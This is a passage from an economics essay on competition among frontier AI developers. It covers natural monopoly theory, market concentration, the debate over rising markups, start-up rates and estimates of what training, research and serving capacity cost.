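A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Frontier AI fits this definition if developers train equivalent models, but more than one developer may still survive. In the example where γ is 3, all three firms cover their costs, even though one firm could have served everyone with a third of the sunk spending.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that AI tends toward natural monopoly because training is expensive, inference is cheap, and a single model can serve many uses. Early leaders, they added, had already secured scarce chips, data and engineers, and had begun to keep their methods secret. They expected few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it, and concluded that regulators should keep the frontier open to newcomers and might have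 to supervise the leaders' prices and quality, as they do for public utilities.

Fourteen months later, the frontier looked much less like a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals in 2023. xAI, founded in March 2023, ranked third. When users compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, OpenAI's best model would be expected to beat Google's 55% of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's 58%. Korinek and Vipra thought prices were close to marginal cost.

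Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk that the market could tip, meaning that losses would drive out most competitors and leave one or a few firms with lasting monopoly profits, as happened with many online platforms. Economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch make tipping more likely in AI, as they did for platforms. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, are much weaker in AI, since one person gains little from another's use of ChatGPT. Rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

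Sutton's theory suggests that developers spend more because there are more customers to win. Costs and revenue should therefore grow roughly together, and the number of firms should change little, even if training eventually costs hundreds of billions of dollars. By the same reasoning, a rapidly growing market does not guarantee that newcomers will be able to afford to build frontier models.

So far, concentration has fallen while training costs have risen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index for AI inference services fell 54% over three years, from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,100, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and the top four firms' combined share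 dropped from about 95% to 81%.

These figures rule out the simplest prediction, that rising costs would keep the first leader in front. They are compatible with Sutton's theory, which is about how many firms can cover their costs in the long run. A young industry may hold more firms than that while investors are willing to fund losses. The shares also cover sales of AI services in general, including followers' cheaper models, so they do not show how many firms can stay at the frontier. If the index kept falling for years while the leaders' spending kept pace with revenue, that would be evidence against the theory.

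### Four ways the market could settle

Gahntz's four futures, which turn on how interchangeable and how costly models become, correspond closely to different assumptions in this theory.

In the Big AI scenario, models stay different from one another and each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last. This is closest to Sutton's case of a few firms in a quality race, and the leaders' valuations are based on it. Even in this scenario, high markups do not guarantee high profits. In the example with γ at 3, each of the three leaders earned 11% of the market's revenue and put almost 10% back into development. Investors would do well only if the leaders competed less on quality or one pulled far ahead.

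In the scenario called Brent Crude AI, after the grade of oil, models are interchangeable but so expensive that only very large companies can produce them. Economic theory suggests that this market would support even fewer firms than one with the same costs and more distinct products, because fiercer price competition would leave each firm less money to cover its sunk cost. Customers would pay low prices until enough firms had left the market.

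Generic AI is the scenario in which the cost of building and running a capable model falls sharply and many companies catch up, so that models become like medicines whose patents have expired. This would require the lower costs to help the companies catching up more than the leaders, as cheap imitation does. If training became equally cheaper for everyone, the firms in Sutton's theory would spend the savings on better models.

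In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, while firms with private data and close ties to a particular industry have lasting advantages in that field. This resembles Sutton's case of separate lines of research, with many leaders overall but perhaps only one or two in each field. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model could then have fewer options than the total number of developers suggests.

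Gahntz sees risks of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though at different layers of the industry. Application developers do well where models become cheap and interchangeable, while companies that supply chips and compute do well in every scenario.

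## What do entry rates and markups show across the wider economy?

Frontier AI is only a few years old, too new to show whether entry restrains its leaders in the long run, but the rest of the economy has a longer record. Since about 1980, the United States has created fewer new firms for its size, and some economists think its largest companies now price much further above marginal cost. If both trends are real and one explains the other, new firms were losing their power to discipline incumbents in industries far cheaper to enter than AI. Economists still disagree about how large the trends are and whether they are connected.

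### Fewer new firms, then a surge of applications

*The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2014) tracks the start-up rate, meaning new firms with employees as a share of all firms with employees. The rate averaged 12.0% in the late 1980s and 10.6% just before the recession that began at the end of 2007, then fell below 8%.

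*Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024) attributes more than half of the long decline in the entry rate to slower growth in the workforce. Firms of a given age employ about as many people as firms of that age did decades ago, so a growing workforce needs a growing number of firms. If 8% of firms close each year and the workforce grows by 2.5%, new firms must make up about 10.5% of the total to keep the average firm the same size. If the workforce grows by 0.5%, they need to make up only about 8.5%. This part of the decline does not imply that incumbents have found a way to keep rivals out.

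Retail chains explain another part of the fall in the start-up rate. When a chain opened a shop in a new town and an independent shop closed, the town gained a competitor, but the start-up rate did not count it because the chain was an existing firm. The rate would leave out Meta's arrival at the AI frontier for the same reason.

The fall after 2000 is harder to explain away because it reached high-technology industries, where fewer young firms grew very fast. In a later paper (2020), Decker and colleagues found that productivity still varied as much between firms as before, but that productive firms no longer expanded as readily. That suggests something was holding them back, which could be regulation or the cost of hiring as easily as the power of incumbents.

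Applications to start a business have since risen sharply. Finney (2026), in *The Receipts // Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*, counts more than 400,000 in every month since January 2022. The monthly average rose from 425,000 in 2022 to 468,000 in 2025, and to 483,000 in the first four months of 2026. In November 2025 the Census Bureau recorded 535,041, up 7.1% from October.

Most of these applications never lead to a firm with employees. The Census Bureau (2026) projected that those filed in June 2026 would produce 29,741 employers within a year, or roughly one for every sixteen applications at this year's average rate. Its projection for September was 1.4% higher than for August. These are forecasts, and the quarterly count of employers that have actually formed stops at the end of 2023. The annual series, which begins in 1978 and appears in the Census Bureau's *2023 Business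 Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), stops there too. The surge may have ended the long decline, but it is too early to tell how many of the new firms will grow large enough to compete seriously with incumbents.

### Do firms still enter where profits are high?

An economy can gain thousands of cafés while no new firms enter its most profitable industries. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tested the link between profit and entry directly in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019).

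Gutiérrez and Philippon measure expected profit with Tobin's Q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by what it would cost to replace their assets. If Q is 2, investors will pay $2 for every dollar of assets, so a newcomer that could assemble the same assets for $1 should want to enter. They estimated how strongly the number of firms in American industries responded to Q over forty years. Until the late 1990s, more firms entered where Q was high. After that, the response dropped to about zero.

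They found that regulation and lobbying fitted the pattern across industries. New rules held back small firms more than large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Two other possible causes did not fit the pattern. One was larger economies of scale, which would weaken the response of entry to Q because a small newcomer could no longer expect a profit when Q was high. The other was technology that costs more to adopt.

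The weak point is how Q is measured. Official accounts leave out much of what a modern company owns, such as software it wrote for its own use and the know-how of its staff. If those assets have grown, Q makes copying an incumbent look cheaper than it is, and outsiders may be staying away because entry would not be profitable. That explanation would fit AI better than lobbying does, because a leading developer's value depends heavily on knowing how to train models.

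### How economists estimate markups

Entry matters to customers mainly through the prices that incumbents can charge, so many economists have turned to markups. Outsiders rarely observe marginal cost, but Robert Hall showed in the 1980s that they can infer it if a firm produces at the lowest cost it can. The method needs one input that the firm can adjust freely, such as materials, and two numbers about that input. The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input. The revenue share is what the firm spends on the input, divided by its sales. Then

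markup = output elasticity ÷ revenue share.

Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million, spends $70 million on variable inputs and has an output elasticity of 0.85. Using 1% more inputs costs it $0.70 million and yields 0.85% more output, worth $0.85 million at the current price. Each extra dollar of cost produces goods that sell for $1.21, so the markup is 0.85 ÷ 0.70 = 1.21. If the firm needed only $53 million of inputs for the same sales, its markup would be 0.85 ÷ 0.53 = 1.60.

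De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, applied this formula to the accounts of American listed companies from 1955 to 2016. These companies are few, but they employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. The study used the cost of goods sold, which covers materials, energy and the labour that goes directly into products, as the variable input. The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016.

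The median markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. Low-markup firms also lost sales to high-markup ones. The pattern hardly changed when De Loecker and colleagues held the elasticity at 0.85 in every year, so the rise in markups came from sales growing faster than the cost of goods sold.

### The dispute over the rise

The formula is simple, but *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the markup estimate as a residual. It absorbs every error in the elasticity, the accounting data and the assumption that firms can adjust the input freely. The review compares studies that used the same data and reached different results.

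James Traina objected in 2018 that the cost of goods sold is too narrow a measure of variable cost. Firms now spend relatively more on marketing, management and offices, which accountants record separately as overhead. When Traina counted both as variable costs, the rise in markups since 1950 almost vanished. De Loecker and colleagues replied that overhead had grown from 15% to 21% of total cost, but that markups had grown by more. Markups still rise steeply in a version of their estimate that treats overhead as a separate input. The disagreement is over whether a firm that sells 1% more must also spend 1% more on overhead. Many firms need not spend that much more on their head office, which favours De Loecker and colleagues, but advertising and sales staff are less clear cases.

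Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle offer another explanation in their 2024 paper, *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*: the measured rise may reflect changes in technology. If a factory automates and uses less labour and material per dollar of sales, its revenue share falls, and the formula gives a higher markup unless the economist also lowers the elasticity. De Loecker and colleagues estimated elasticities for very broad groups, one of which treats steelworks and car plants as using the same technology. Foster and colleagues examined census data on American factories from 1977 to 2012. They also found rising markups when they used broad groups, but no rise when they used narrow industries and estimated the elasticity statistically.

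Other choices affect markup estimates as much. In theory, any freely adjustable input should give the same markup. Devesh Raval found that American manufacturing markups nearly doubled between 1970 and 2010 when he estimated them using labour, but halved when he used materials. Mert Demirer found that most of the rise in markups since 1961 disappears if the model allows technical progress to make labour in particular more productive. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that output elasticities have not risen, and that much of the increase in markups comes from the falling revenue share of variable inputs and a shift of sales to high-markup firms. Their argument would be more convincing if labour and materials gave similar estimates.

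A more basic problem is that the accounts record revenue but not how many units a firm sold. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when economists therefore estimate the effect of inputs on revenue instead of on output. In the example above, 1% more input yields 0.85% more output. But a firm with a markup of 1.21 must cut its price to sell more, so its revenue rises by only 0.70%. The formula then gives 0.70 ÷ 0.70 = 1, as it would for any firm that maximises its profit, however much market power it has.

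This criticism mainly weakens estimates of the level of markups. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026) argue in *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation* that financial statements can still show how markups change over time and differ between firms.

The most damaging challenge to the headline figure uses the same method on a fuller sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of these came from companies that do not report overhead as a separate line, including Ford, Delta and UPS in some years, although the calculation does not need that line. Firms that omit it tend to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out pushed the average up.

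With those firms restored, the average markup still reaches about 1.6 by 2016, but almost entirely because of finance. The database counts a bank's interest income as sales and usually leaves its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold, so the mortgage company Fannie Mae appears to have a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

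De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few small drug companies, with costs but hardly any sales, had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry, and the result barely changed. Removing only those few small companies raised the estimated increase in markups to half the original estimate, according to a summary of the exchange by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*. Benkard and colleagues object to removing only those companies because it discards low-markup outliers and keeps high-markup ones.

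| Study | Data | What the economists varied | Average markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues | Listed firms, 1980–2016 | Original estimate | 1.21 → 1.61 |
| Traina | Listed firms, 1950–2016 | Cost of goods sold only | 1.19 → 1.45 |
| Traina | Listed firms, 1950–2016 | Overhead included | 1.15 → 1.17 |
| Foster and colleagues | Factories, 1977–2012 | Broad industries | 1.35 → 1.48 |
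| Foster and colleagues | Factories, 1977–2012 | Narrow industries | 1.25 → 1.25 |
| Demirer | Manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Standard technology | 1.30 → 1.50 |
| Demirer | Manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Labour-saving progress allowed | 1.25 → 1.30 |
| Benkard and colleagues | Listed firms, mid-1980s–2016 | Dropped firms restored, finance excluded | 1.30 → 1.35 |

Chad Syverson suggested in 2019 that economists check the markup estimates against prices. Conlon, Miller and colleagues explain in *Rising Markups, Rising Prices?* that a higher markup means higher prices unless marginal cost falls. An increase in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 over 36 years implies that prices rose 33% relative to marginal costs, or about 0.8% a year. That is small enough to go unnoticed if technology was cutting costs at the same time. The check gives reason to doubt the estimates, but it can't settle whether they are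 right without data on marginal cost.

Baker and Scott Morton defend the older view that American market power has grown for decades, pointing out that several studies reached it by very different methods, each with its own vulnerabilities. Agreement among the markup studies is weaker evidence, because many of them rely on the same company accounts. The evidence for a broad increase in markups now looks weak, but two parts of the original finding have held up better. The highest markups have risen, though by about half as much as De Loecker and colleagues first estimated, and sales have moved towards the firms that charge them.

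### High markups without high profits

Suppose a firm's marginal cost is $10 a unit and its average cost, including development and overhead, is $16. If it charges $16, its markup is 1.6 and its profit is zero. In general, as Fernald and colleagues show,

profit as a share of sales = 1 − (average cost ÷ marginal cost) ÷ markup.

That is why the three leaders in the example of Sutton's theory each kept only about 1% of the market's revenue as profit despite markups of 1.5. In an industry with negligible fixed costs, a markup of 1.6 would leave 37.5% of sales as profit.

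De Loecker and colleagues estimate that markups rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, while average profit rose from about 1% of sales to 8%. By the formula, average cost must have risen from about 1.20 times marginal cost to 1.48 times. If profit had stayed at 1% of sales, covering those higher costs would still have required a markup of about 1.50. On this rough calculation, nearly three-quarters of the rise in markups could have paid for fixed costs, and the rest went to profit.

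So the same numbers support a milder conclusion than "firms charge far more than they need to". They also imply that economies of scale became much stronger across the economy within a generation. In 2019, Susanto Basu doubted that the largest markup estimates were consistent with other evidence on profits and scale. Smaller estimates, such as those of Benkard and colleagues, do not imply such a large increase in economies of scale.

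A high markup can do harm even when the firm earns no profit. If a unit costs $10 to supply and sells for $16, someone who would pay $13 goes without it. Basu stresses that this is why the loss to society depends on markups. Entry can close the gap between price and average cost, but it cannot remove this loss, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again.

### Superstar firms or weak competition?

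Average markups can rise without any firm raising its own. Suppose one firm has a markup of 1.2 and three-quarters of sales, while another has a markup of 1.8 and the remaining quarter. The sales-weighted average is 1.35. If customers move until each firm has half of sales, the average rises to 1.5.

Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that concentration rose because competition had become tougher. In their account, globalisation and new technology made it easier for customers to find the best product, so the most productive firms took a larger share of sales. Those firms spend less of their revenue on wages, and labour's share of national income fell as they grew. Concentration may also have been rising for much longer than the debate suggests. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found a persistent increase over a century,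 strongest where firms invested most in research and information technology.

The opposing view is that incumbents used mergers, lobbying and control over essential inputs to protect themselves. If so, investment should weaken and prices should rise as an industry concentrates, whereas if better firms are winning, productivity should rise and prices should be lower than they would otherwise have been.

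*From Good to Bad Concentration*, by Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon, finds that industries concentrated in the 1990s while price competition got tougher and the leaders became more productive. After 2000, concentration came with lower investment, higher prices and slower productivity growth. Philippon is cautious about the later period in his NBER summary, *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*. He writes that "a fair assessment is that we do not know for sure," because economists lack good price data for individual firms and struggle to adjust for workers' skills.

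Benkard and colleagues add evidence against a general weakening of competition. De Loecker and colleagues had attributed a third of the rise in markups to firms raising their own and two-thirds to the movement of sales between firms. In the fuller sample without finance, existing firms' markups fell on average, but the movement of sales more than offset this. That fits the superstar account better than one in which incumbents everywhere gained the power to raise prices. It also fits a shift of spending into newer markets where competition was weak from the start.

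Concentration figures cannot decide between these explanations because they depend on how economists define the market. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* used census data from 1992 to 2017 and found that sales became more concentrated within American counties, while employment became less concentrated. The difference arose because workers moved out of concentrated industries such as steel and into services such as hairdressing. AI developers sell worldwide, so geography matters less for them, but their measured concentration still depends on whether economists group customers who need a frontier model with those who don't.

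The two accounts may also describe the same firms at different ages. A company can win its customers with a better product and later defend its position by other means, which would produce the sequence that Covarrubias and colleagues report. So how a leader got to the top is weak evidence of whether anyone can still displace it.

### The life cycle of a concentrated industry

Many industries have gone from crowded to concentrated. Hundreds of firms tried to make cars in early twentieth-century America, and a few survived. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, model this process and ask when a government should step in.

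In this model, firms enter a new industry small and with high marginal costs. Each year, a small firm has some chance of a breakthrough that lets it produce cheaply at scale or, in another reading, gives it a star product. That chance can make it worth staying in the industry despite losing money every year. Suppose a firm loses $1 billion a year, has a 10% chance each year of becoming large, and would then earn $2 billion a year. At a 10% interest rate, being large is worth $20 billion, so a 10% chance of becoming large is worth $2 billion, more than the $1 billion annual loss.

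Each rival that becomes large reduces what the remaining small firms could earn by doing the same. Once a large firm could expect to earn only $0.8 billion a year, a small firm's chance of becoming large in a given year would be worth $0.8 billion, less than the cost of staying in the market. Small firms then drop out, usually a few at a time, until only large ones remain. The number of firms can keep rising until shortly before these exits begin, so heavy entry today is poor evidence that many firms will compete later.

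Beraja and Buera find that the right policy depends on how much larger the winners become than other firms. If the gap is enormous, small firms stay only for the chance of winning, so the government can support entry today by promising to subsidise them later if the industry ends up too concentrated. If the gap is modest, firms also depend on their early profits, and help has to start sooner.

Beraja and Buera compared firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of size in 155 industries financed by venture capital, to see where digital and AI industries fall. In the median industry, the large firms were 40 times the size of the small ones. The ratio was above 35 in more than 80% of industries and about 120 in a few, such as platforms for holiday rentals. The American car industry had a ratio of 33 when its number of firms peaked. Beraja and Buera conclude that most digital and AI industries need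 early intervention less than car-making did.

A ratio of 40 is not far from 33, so the comparison alone is weak evidence for treating AI differently from cars. The argument for waiting also assumes that the government will keep its promise to pay subsidies later. Beraja and Buera show that these subsidies may be so large that a government would later prefer not to pay them, in which case it has to give some help early as well. In the basic model, a newcomer also has the same chance of a breakthrough however far ahead the others are. If leading AI developers build up know-how that outsiders cannot copy, a subsidy that arrives after the shakeout would produce much less competition.

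The OECD is less willing to wait. Its brief, which draws on firm-level work by Calligaris and colleagues (2026) in *Competition in the age of AI*, describes lively competition among model developers but structural risks in chips, cloud services and data. The OECD acknowledges that early action can hamper innovation but warns that late action may leave concentration too entrenched to undo. Like Beraja and Buera, it thinks today's rivalry might not last, but they disagree about how easily a government could restore it.

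### What carries over to AI developers

The national start-up rate is the economy-wide measure least relevant to frontier AI. It depends partly on workforce growth and the spread of retail chains, which have little to do with how many companies can train a frontier model. A few thousand extra applications to start businesses would not change the number of companies able to do so. Even a surge in AI start-ups would mostly add firms that build AI applications.

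The markup formula applies to AI developers in principle, but they violate its main assumption, that a firm can freely adjust some input at a known price. A developer's main variable input is compute, which it often buys under contracts it cannot cancel and sometimes cannot get more of at any listed price. If doubling the chips doubles the requests served, the output elasticity is 1, and the formula gives a markup of 2 for a developer that spends half its revenue on the compute that serves customers. But if that developer is short of chips and would pay 1.5 times its contract rate for more, the true cost of serving one more customer is 1.5 times the contract cost, because that customer displaces another use of the chips. Its true markup is then 1.33. If the developer has idle chips instead, the formula understates its markup.

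Traina's question about overhead matters even more for AI developers. A developer with revenue of $10 billion might spend $4 billion on compute to answer requests and another $4 billion on compute for research and training. Its markup is 2.5 if only the first sum is a variable cost and 1.25 if both are. Training compute does not grow with the number of requests, so 2.5 is the correct markup. But inferring market power directly from that figure would be the mistake Traina warned against, because the developer must still train new models to keep its customers. After paying for all its compute, it has $2 billion left for staff and everything else.

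In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, proposes a dashboard for AI in place of any single measure. It would track market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in the ranking of firms, switching by customers, and access to essential inputs, with weights that vary by technology and over time. The weights would leave a regulator considerable discretion, but the dashboard would at least separate cases that an average markup doesn't distinguish. If customers moved from a cheap developer to an expensive one because its model was better, the industry's average markup would rise just as it would if every developer raised its prices, and only the switching data would show the difference.

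Gutiérrez and Philippon tested whether high valuations attract new firms in other industries, and their test may be the most useful one for AI. Investors already value the leading AI developers as though large profits are coming, so a shortage of serious newcomers would suggest that entry is failing in AI too. The shortage alone would not show whether the leaders were keeping newcomers out or a competitive model cost too much to build.

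## How much does it cost to build a competitive model?

Before a developer can take many customers from a leader, it must pay for the final training run that produces its model, the months of experiments and the research staff behind that run, and enough chips to answer customers' requests. Many of the experiments fail. Public debate focuses mostly on the final run, although leading developers now spend far more on the other two. The total cost also depends on whether "competitive" means matching today's best model or last year's.

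### The final training run

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for later ones. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that training costs grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5.

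At that rate, a $500 million run becomes a $1 billion run in about seven months and a $10 billion run in less than two and a half years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that training costs have grown more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016. Even at that slower rate, the cost of a $500 million run would pass $1 billion within a year.

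Cottier and colleagues measure amortised cost, which spreads the price of the chips over their working life and counts only the part used by the run. If a developer buys a cluster of chips for $5 billion, expects it to last five years and uses it for a three-month run, the amortised cost is $250 million. The developer still needs $5 billion to start. A newcomer could instead rent the same chips for three months for $250 million plus the owner's profit.

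The cost of the run is sunk whether the developer rents or owns its chips, but an owner can sell or reuse the chips, and a renter can stop early. If the first month's results are poor, the newcomer in the example can stop after losing about $83 million, unless its contract commits it for longer. That weakens McAfee and Mialon's reason for waiting, because the newcomer can see how the run is going before it has spent everything.

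### How much compute a frontier model needs

The figures for the largest runs may overstate what it takes to reach the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes training after the first stage.

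A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million at a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, so the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions.

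Kaplan's disclosure is the best available evidence on one developer because it comes from inside the company, but it covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic improved one of its mid-sized models partly by distillation from a larger one. If so, the mid-sized model's count understates what a newcomer would need, since a newcomer has no larger model of its own and would have to distil a rival's.

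Outside estimates are clearly shaky. After Kaplan's post, Nesov cut an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. Epoch AI's growth rates also rest on estimates for developers that publish little, and those rates describe the biggest models. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, more than 25 times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

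### Research costs more than the final run

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That many chips could supply the 70 million chip-hours needed for a run of 10^26 operations in less than two days. No developer would run a single job across all its chips, but a run of that size takes up little of a leader's compute.

The rest goes to answering customers' requests or to research. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections, so they are less certain. The figures cover different periods, so the shares are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

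| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total spending | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Compute for research and training | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Compute for answering requests | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m with other costs (30%) | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
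| Other | included above | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

A $140 million training run would have taken about 3% of Anthropic's research compute in 2025. Final runs take a larger share in total because a developer trains several models a year and some runs are larger, but even a run the size of Grok 4's would have taken only about 17%. The rest went to experiments, including those that showed which methods were worth using in the final run.

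The table also shows economies of scale. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute, MiniMax $2.70 and Z.ai $6.80. The gap would have been far wider if MiniMax and Z.ai had tried to match Anthropic's research budget. On an annualized basis, Z.ai spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research compute, and MiniMax about a twenty-second.

Research spending is also mostly sunk. A developer that closes can sell its chips, and it might sell its model and code, but a buyer with a better model would pay little for those. Much of what the developer learned is in the heads of its staff, who can take jobs with a rival. A newcomer needs a little less cash for staff than Epoch AI's spending figures suggest, because AI companies pay partly in shares and Epoch AI counts those as spending. This helps only if people want the newcomer's shares.

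Research spending increasingly goes into training after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data from Kaplan's post on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

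A newcomer can enter more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model, whose pretraining somebody else has paid for, and spending its own money on the later stages. But copying only a leader's pretraining run, the part whose cost outsiders can most easily estimate, would not produce the leader's model.

### Capacity to serve customers

A newcomer that rents chips by the hour has almost no fixed cost for answering requests. If it builds its own data centre, most of the cost is fixed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The owner can recover part of that by selling the servers or renting them out.

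Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 answering requests that brought in $4.5 billion. At the same ratio of costs to revenue, a newcomer that wanted $10 billion of annual revenue would have to spend $6 billion a year on compute. A one-gigawatt data centre written off over five years costs about $8.5 billion a year, so $6 billion would pay for at most 0.7 gigawatts. Building that much capacity could cost up to $27 billion, more than fifty times as much as a $500 million training run. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

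A newcomer that rents chips can avoid the $27 billion and add more as customers arrive. Renting brings AI a little closer to Baumol's contestable market, unless suppliers have no spare chips or will rent them only on multi-year contracts.

Newer methods have moved some of the cost of producing better answers from training to serving. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now improve answers by letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it replies. A new entrant that relies on this has lower fixed costs to spread over its first customers, but it needs more chips to serve each one.

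Research and serving together have pushed total compute bills far beyond the price of any one model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. A newcomer does not need to match those totals to train one good model, but it might have to approach them to serve as many customers and run as many experiments.

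### Catching up gets cheaper while keeping up gets dearer

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, with most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated that this progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.49 a year, so the cost of reaching that level falls about ninefold a year.

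Suppose today's best model cost $500 million to train. After one year, a follower that knew the latest methods could match it for $500 million ÷ (6 × 1.49), or about $56 million. After two years, matching it would cost about $6 million. If the leaders' training costs kept growing 3.5 times a year, a frontier run would cost $1.75 billion after one year and $6.1 billion after two.

| Cost of the final run | Today | In one year | In two years |
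|---|---|---|---|
| Building the frontier model of the day | $500m | $1,750m | $6,100m |
| Matching today's frontier model | $500m | $56m | $6m |
| Staying one year behind the frontier | $16m | $56m | $196m |

The last row is the one that matters for discipline, because customers compare a follower's model with the current best. A follower that wants to restrain the leaders for more than one generation therefore has to stay a constant distance behind the frontier. That costs about a thirtieth of what the leaders are spending at the time, but the cost grows as fast as theirs. Staying closer costs more. On the same assumptions, staying six months behind costs about 18% as much as leading, and staying three months behind costs about 42%.

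Nesov makes a similar calculation for an actual model. If Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0, and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching that model still takes 10^26 operations. At the hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, and Fable 5.2 has already overtaken Fable 5.0. The operation count and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but they show how catching up can cost much less than the leader spent and still be too expensive for most firms.

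Whether a follower gets the sixfold saving depends on how quickly it learns the methods behind it. If every improvement stayed secret, the follower would benefit only from cheaper chips, and matching today's model after a year would cost $336 million instead of $56 million. In practice, some methods spread through published papers, open-weight models and staff who change employers. Distillation can lower the cost further by letting the follower copy what the methods achieved without learning them.

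The table also covers only the final training run. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in six months and $312 million in total, so a follower pays much more than the cost of training one catch-up model. It has to run its own experiments to adapt methods it has only heard about.

Compute still matters when methods improve, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a leader with ten times the compute can try many more ideas, it may find more of the improvements, and followers would then depend on how soon those improvements spread. A leader that kept its methods secret for two years would have an advantage that estimates of training cost would not show.

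### A model for less than $10 million

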